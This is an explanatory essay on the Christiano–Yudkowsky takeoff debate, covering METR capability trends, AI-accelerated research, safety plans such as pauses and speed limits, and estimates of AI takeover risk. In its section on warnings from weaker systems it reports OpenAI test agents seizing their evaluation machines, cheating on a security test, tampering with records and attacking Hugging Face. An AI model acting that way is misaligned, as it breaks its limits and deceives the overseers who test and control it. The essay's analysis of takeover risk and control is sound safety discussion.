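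But Christiano also warned that the bet was a poor test of their main disagreement. Nobody had a trend in olympiad results to extend, few people had invested in automated proof, and proving theorems had little economic value. His own theory allowed for jumps in such a field, so a jump there would be weak evidence about fields where many people work. He had never worked in the field himself, and said he was mostly testing an intuition about how hard the problems were. One commenter argued that the result should hardly change observers' minds, because neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

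The progress that led up to the gold medal further weakens the case for a jump. By April 2024, researchers had built a system that solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard, which Christiano had said would not surprise him. Gold came a year later. Before that contest, Christiano had said that public progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He lost because AI improved faster than he thought likely, but each stage had a recognisable predecessor.

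The speed does fit another of Yudkowsky's predictions. In 2021 he expected AI to pass through the range of human ability faster and faster, as it had in Go compared with chess. Go programs took about four years to get from strong amateur play to beating the best human, and chess programs took much longer. In olympiad mathematics the last stages took a year or two. Christiano had also expected such transitions to take years rather than decades, so the result confirms a belief they shared.

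### A steeper slope or a jump

The most recent measurements show very fast progress, and some show that it has accelerated. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

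Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold each year, which is extremely fast but still steady growth. A jump would be a new model far above the trend set by earlier models. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so we can compare them only roughly. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes a little under five doublings, or about one every four months. These two figures are consistent with steady growth, but two points can't rule out a jump.

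AI Impacts' definition works badly when progress is this fast. At one doubling every 3.6 months, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about ten billion. If one model had a horizon of 27 hours, the next would need a horizon of more than 100 million years of full-time work to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A model that arrived one year early would have a horizon of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. By the survey's standard this jump would be trivial, yet going from a few days' work to almost two months' might be the kind of surprise that people worry about. It is more useful here to ask how much better each model is than the last.

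METR also studied how the pace has changed, using internal data that Anthropic let it access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

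A laboratory that makes two years' progress every year will be ten years ahead of its old trend after ten years, even if no single model is much better than the one before. Land-speed records followed roughly this pattern. When jet-propelled cars arrived, the record's annual rise went from about 2 miles an hour to about 164, but Grace found no robust jump. But that case may be unusual. Fifteen of the 38 trends in the survey had a sharp change of pace at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a sudden acceleration should make people more alert to jumps.

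METR's estimate fits Christiano's account of self-improvement better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021, Christiano described a stage in which AI doubles the speed of research while people are still involved, and Anthropic now seems to have reached something close to it. But Anthropic is only one company, METR measured only well-specified tasks, and some of the speed-up may have other causes.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu,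 one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

The two companies may be measuring different things, or AI may be speeding up research at one of them sooner than at the other. Either way, the reports describe steady progress at one company and faster progress at the other, and neither describes a model that suddenly did something its predecessors couldn't do at all.

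### Whether present systems can test the claim

Yudkowsky can reply that none of this tests his main prediction. In 2021 he said he was more confident about what happens once AI no longer depends on people, which he described as rising out of a "metaphorical atmosphere". Until then, he expected progress to be messy and hard to predict. Some participants in recent forum discussions also point out that the old debate was mostly about AI far more advanced than any that exists now.

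The logic is sound, because if the break comes when AI can carry out all of AI research without help, progress could be perfectly smooth until then. Water likewise warms smoothly until it boils, and a thermometer reading of 80°C is no evidence that it won't. But by the same reasoning, Yudkowsky can't use AlphaGo and GPT-3 as evidence for his view. If jumps in weak systems are evidence for a later break, then the absence of jumps must be at least weak evidence against one.

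Some of what the two men said in 2021 does apply to present systems. Christiano named observations that would move him towards Yudkowsky's view:

- a big break in the relation between the size of models and their performance
- a single new design that improved models as much as making them ten times larger, on tasks that look economically valuable
- AI that looked very intelligent but added little value
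- slow growth of the AI industry as a whole

The last has clearly not happened, since AI revenue and investment have grown enormously. The third is harder to judge, because AI has become very capable while still adding little to world output.

Christiano also named things that he thought would not happen before world output had doubled in four years, though he allowed that they might happen early in such a doubling. One was an automated researcher that could carry out machine-learning experiments from 2020 without human input. Public models can now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, and many experiments from 2020 took no longer than that. The models succeed only about half the time on tasks of that length, so they may not meet his description, but they must be close. The world economy is growing at about 3% a year, so this prediction will fail unless growth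 is about to accelerate sharply.

That would be better evidence for Yudkowsky than AlphaGo or the olympiad bet, but only for his expectation that AI would become very capable before it had changed the world much. He also expected AI research to reach a threshold at which progress suddenly became much faster, and so far its pace seems to have risen in measurable stages. If the speed of AI research doubles again over six months or a year while people are still contributing, Christiano's account will look stronger. If progress stays near its present pace and then a single system improves itself beyond human control within days, Yudkowsky will have been right, and the smooth trends of 2026 will not have predicted it.

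## What the remaining disagreements change in safety plans

Governments and AI companies have to choose safety plans before anyone knows whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right. Some choices would be the same either way. Christiano warned in 2018 that even a "slow" takeoff would last only a few years, and Yudkowsky expects less time than that, so both would reject a plan that leaves alignment research until AI has visibly begun to transform the world. An official who delays preparing because experts favour "slow" takeoff has misunderstood the word. Other choices depend on who is right, including how much to rely on warnings from weaker systems.

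### Warnings from weaker systems

Christiano thought the disagreement mattered for strategy because people need to know what sort of world they will carry out their plans in. If takeoff is slow, as he expected, researchers will have some time to try safety methods on powerful AI, and policymakers will have some time to understand what is happening.

AI companies are counting on that opportunity. The interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026) discusses their common approach of using AI systems to help make later ones safe. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains the reasoning. Solving alignment may be much harder than building an AI that helps to solve it, and checking alignment research should be easier than doing it. GPT-5 might then help to align GPT-6, which would help to align its successor.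 This works only if each model is capable enough to check the next, so it fails if the decisive system can do things its predecessor can't recognise. One reader doubted that checking would stay manageable even without a jump in capability, because people can't easily evaluate a system smarter than they are.

Political plans also depend on warnings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a proposal from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. In the scenario, several alarming events in the late 2020s convince the American government that the situation is getting out of control. World output doesn't have to surge first, so the plan could work even if takeoff doesn't meet the four-year criterion. But it would fail if the first truly frightening system appeared too late for the two rival governments to negotiate.

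Some warnings have already come. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation, according to the introduction to Christiano's November 2026 lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that the agents were cheating on a computer-security test, and that they tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Christiano thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and didn't aim to take full control.

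Yudkowsky never denied that incidents like this would happen, but he doubted that people would respond in proportion. Christiano now has a similar worry. In an interview that the blogger Zvi summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that existing risk assessments would probably not detect a loss of control until it was too late. He also complained that companies hold the most important information, such as the private data behind METR's study of Anthropic. A gradual takeoff gives governments little warning if most of the evidence stays inside the laboratories, so anyone counting on warnings should want companies to disclose more.

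### Trading time now for time later

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known argument for building AGI soon in order to get a slow takeoff. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. If AGI came soon, companies might find it easier to coordinate, and there would be less *compute overhang*, meaning unused computing power that developers could put to use at once.

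*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to state the strongest form of this argument. The two people who wrote it had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and didn't fully accept the case themselves. They grant that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. The argument therefore needs a slow takeoff to be more likely if AGI comes soon. They give two main reasons to think so:

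- In 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all of them Western and most of them openly supportive of safety work. Later there might be more, and they might be less cautious.
- If governments banned large training runs for a few years, chips would keep improving and piling up. The first run after the ban could then be a great leap.

The argument also holds only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. This is plausible, since safety researchers learn more from experiments on powerful systems, and governments usually regulate things that already exist. One reader guessed that pausing AI development for six months now would mean losing about three months later. If so, a pause is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than twice as much as a present one. Another reader thought that, for alignment research, time during takeoff was worth ten times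 as much. The three lost months would then be worth thirty present ones, so the pause would do more harm than good. But if takeoff lasts only hours, as Yudkowsky thinks it may, there will be no months during takeoff to save.

Another objection was that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Someone replied with made-up probabilities of human survival in two possible worlds.

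| | If companies speed up | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard | 0% | 1% |
| Overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |
| Average, if both worlds are equally likely | 25% | 3% |

On these figures, companies should speed up unless they are about 98% sure they are in the first world. But this depends almost entirely on the assumption that speeding up raises the chance of survival in the second world from 5% to 50%. If it raised the chance only to 6%, companies should speed up only if they thought the second world was more likely than the first.

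Altman's claim that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely is also doubtful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that takeoff would probably be slower if AI research became fully automated only around 2045. Kokotajlo, too, links short timelines with a "fast" takeoff. Altman and Kokotajlo don't directly contradict each other, because Altman was talking about the step from AGI to its successors and Kokotajlo was talking about world output. But anyone who applies Altman's claim to Christiano's criterion probably has the relationship backwards.

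A slower takeoff doesn't always make the future better. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future would be worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more than on long ones. Long timelines come last even though they probably bring a slower takeoff. One consideration against a slower takeoff is that war between great powers may be especially likely in the years just before superintelligence, so having fewer of those years could be safer.

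Altman has since become less confident that takeoff will be slow. Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA* quotes him calling a fast takeoff "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago". On 30 November 2026 he called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people that would be relaxed as safety measures improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security.

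On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability.

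In Christiano's example of accelerating research, successive doublings of speed take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. If each doubling requires one new model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the first doubling by only 4%, but the sixth would take 25 days instead of 11. A rule that hardly matters today could therefore slow research considerably later, if every leading developer followed it. It would do little against a single system that improved itself beyond control before anyone had decided to use it for research.

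So companies can influence the length of takeoff, even though they can't choose it freely. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year unless humanity chose to go slower, which he thought it definitely should.

### How large a lead is decisive

A six-month lead over rivals may be a modest commercial advantage or enough to rule the world. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, published on 12 February, Cotra (2026) proposes a measure that helps show the difference. Her baseline is the average pace at which physical technologies, such as batteries, materials and robots, have improved over roughly the past 20 years. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work behind these technologies, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace those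 fields would make in each calendar year.

If AI makes technological progress 10 times faster, a developer six months ahead has technology that is five years more advanced. A country with that advantage would be formidable, but a nuclear-armed rival could still resist it. If progress is 1,000 times faster, the same lead amounts to 500 years of progress, and resistance would probably be hopeless.

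Some plans depend on a lead of that second size. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips AI runs on. A company with a five-year advantage could hardly do that to well-defended rivals. Treaties and shared safety standards, by contrast, depend on nobody having gained such an advantage yet.

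A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay argued that a slow takeoff could be more dangerous than a fast one because several superintelligences would compete, and some of them would probably be unsafe. Making AI safe is likely to make it somewhat less capable, so the safe systems would have to win despite that disadvantage. In a fast takeoff, the first safe superintelligence would face only human opponents, and would only have to be capable enough to stop anyone from building an unsafe one. Raemon, who objects to calling a gradual takeoff "slow", also thinks it may be the more frightening kind.

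Christiano agreed that neither slow nor fast takeoff is strictly easier to survive. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow, and others only if it is fast. He expected neither kind of plan to do very well in the real world, which is messier than either scenario. He had more hope for a plan that works in several simple scenarios than for a collection of plans that each work in one.

Protecting AI models from theft is a good candidate for such a plan. A leading company might want to pause when its newest model looks dangerous. Christiano fears that if a rival steals the model during the pause, the company will be in a close race with someone less able to develop AI safely. Better security would preserve whatever lead the company has, and so its option to pause.

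### "Slow takeoff" as reassurance

Altman's argument supports the claim that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one. Listeners may easily take it to mean that a slow takeoff is safe, which it doesn't show. His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" also had a soothing title. According to Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), the essay tries to persuade as well as inform, and its title suggests that the impact of superintelligence will be manageable and even mundane.

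In February 2026 Altman told an audience in New Delhi that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within a few years. He also defended OpenAI's practice of releasing systems gradually so that society can adapt, saying it had worked "surprisingly well so far", according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026). That record is some evidence that gradual release helps with systems people can still control. It is much weaker evidence that people could adapt to systems that outthink them, especially if each new one arrived a few weeks after the last.

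The reassurance may not be very persuasive. One reader of the case for short timelines had explained it several times to people in the effective altruism movement, where many worry about AI. The reader expected outsiders to find the argument weak and to suspect that companies believed it because it suited them.

News coverage contains no clear example of an official or journalist misreading "slow takeoff" in the way Raemon predicted. Maginative's report on Altman correctly connects "fast takeoff" with rapid recursive self-improvement. The reports on Altman's and Christiano's warnings in late 2026 mostly avoid the jargon and cover superintelligence, speed limits and loss of control. An adviser could still have misread the phrase in private.

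### People who expect hardly any takeoff

Cotra uses her measure to compare three views of what would happen if AI automated all the intellectual work of science in mid-2028. On the classic "fast" view, AI would improve itself to a godlike level within months, with little visible change in physical technology. It would then create things within months, weeks or even days that people would have needed centuries to invent. On the "slow" view, the feedback from AI improving AI would become strong only after AI also automated the physical work it depends on, such as making chips and building power plants. People would see more signs beforehand, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years.

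The third view is that there will be hardly any takeoff. Cotra suspects that most people who are unconcerned about human extinction from AI hold this view, including many who think AGI is very close. They expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to keep it from slowing down. Some think AI will keep growth in the richest economies at 2% a year for a while longer, or add half a percentage point. Cotra, by contrast, said in an interview that there was a good chance of 10,000 years of progress by 2050, an average of about 400 years of progress per calendar year.

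On this account, the widest gap is between the sceptics and everyone else. Christiano and Yudkowsky differ about how suddenly AI will transform the world, but the sceptics don't expect it to do so at all. Some of the gap is about words, because people with the shortest timelines often use "AGI" for something milder. Cotra avoids the word in her question by describing what the AI can do, but the answers would still be very far apart.

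AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote speech at a machine-learning conference, gives a careful version of the sceptical view. The speaker argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that this is an excellent time to learn skills that complement AI. But he treats AI as a normal technology only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. His advice on jobs could therefore be sound for years and still not help governments decide what to do about self-improving AI.

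Christiano thinks that exception may be close. On 9 November 2026, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the chance at roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower, but called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government action. He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion.

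His estimates had risen quickly. Infobae reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By November he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He raised his estimates mainly because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In his second lecture, covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said there was no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

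A government that was waiting for several years of extraordinary growth as a warning would never get it if superintelligence arrived within a year and world output doubled in the year after. This would be true even if the technology had improved without a jump. Christiano now wants developers to pause work on better AI algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. Yudkowsky also wants people to act before any threshold is visible, so their plans for when to act have moved closer together than their theories of takeoff have.

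The AI Futures Project has also shortened its forecasts, and its members now expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks this is somewhat less likely than not, but argues that a plan that needs more time is a bad plan. He also thinks a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.
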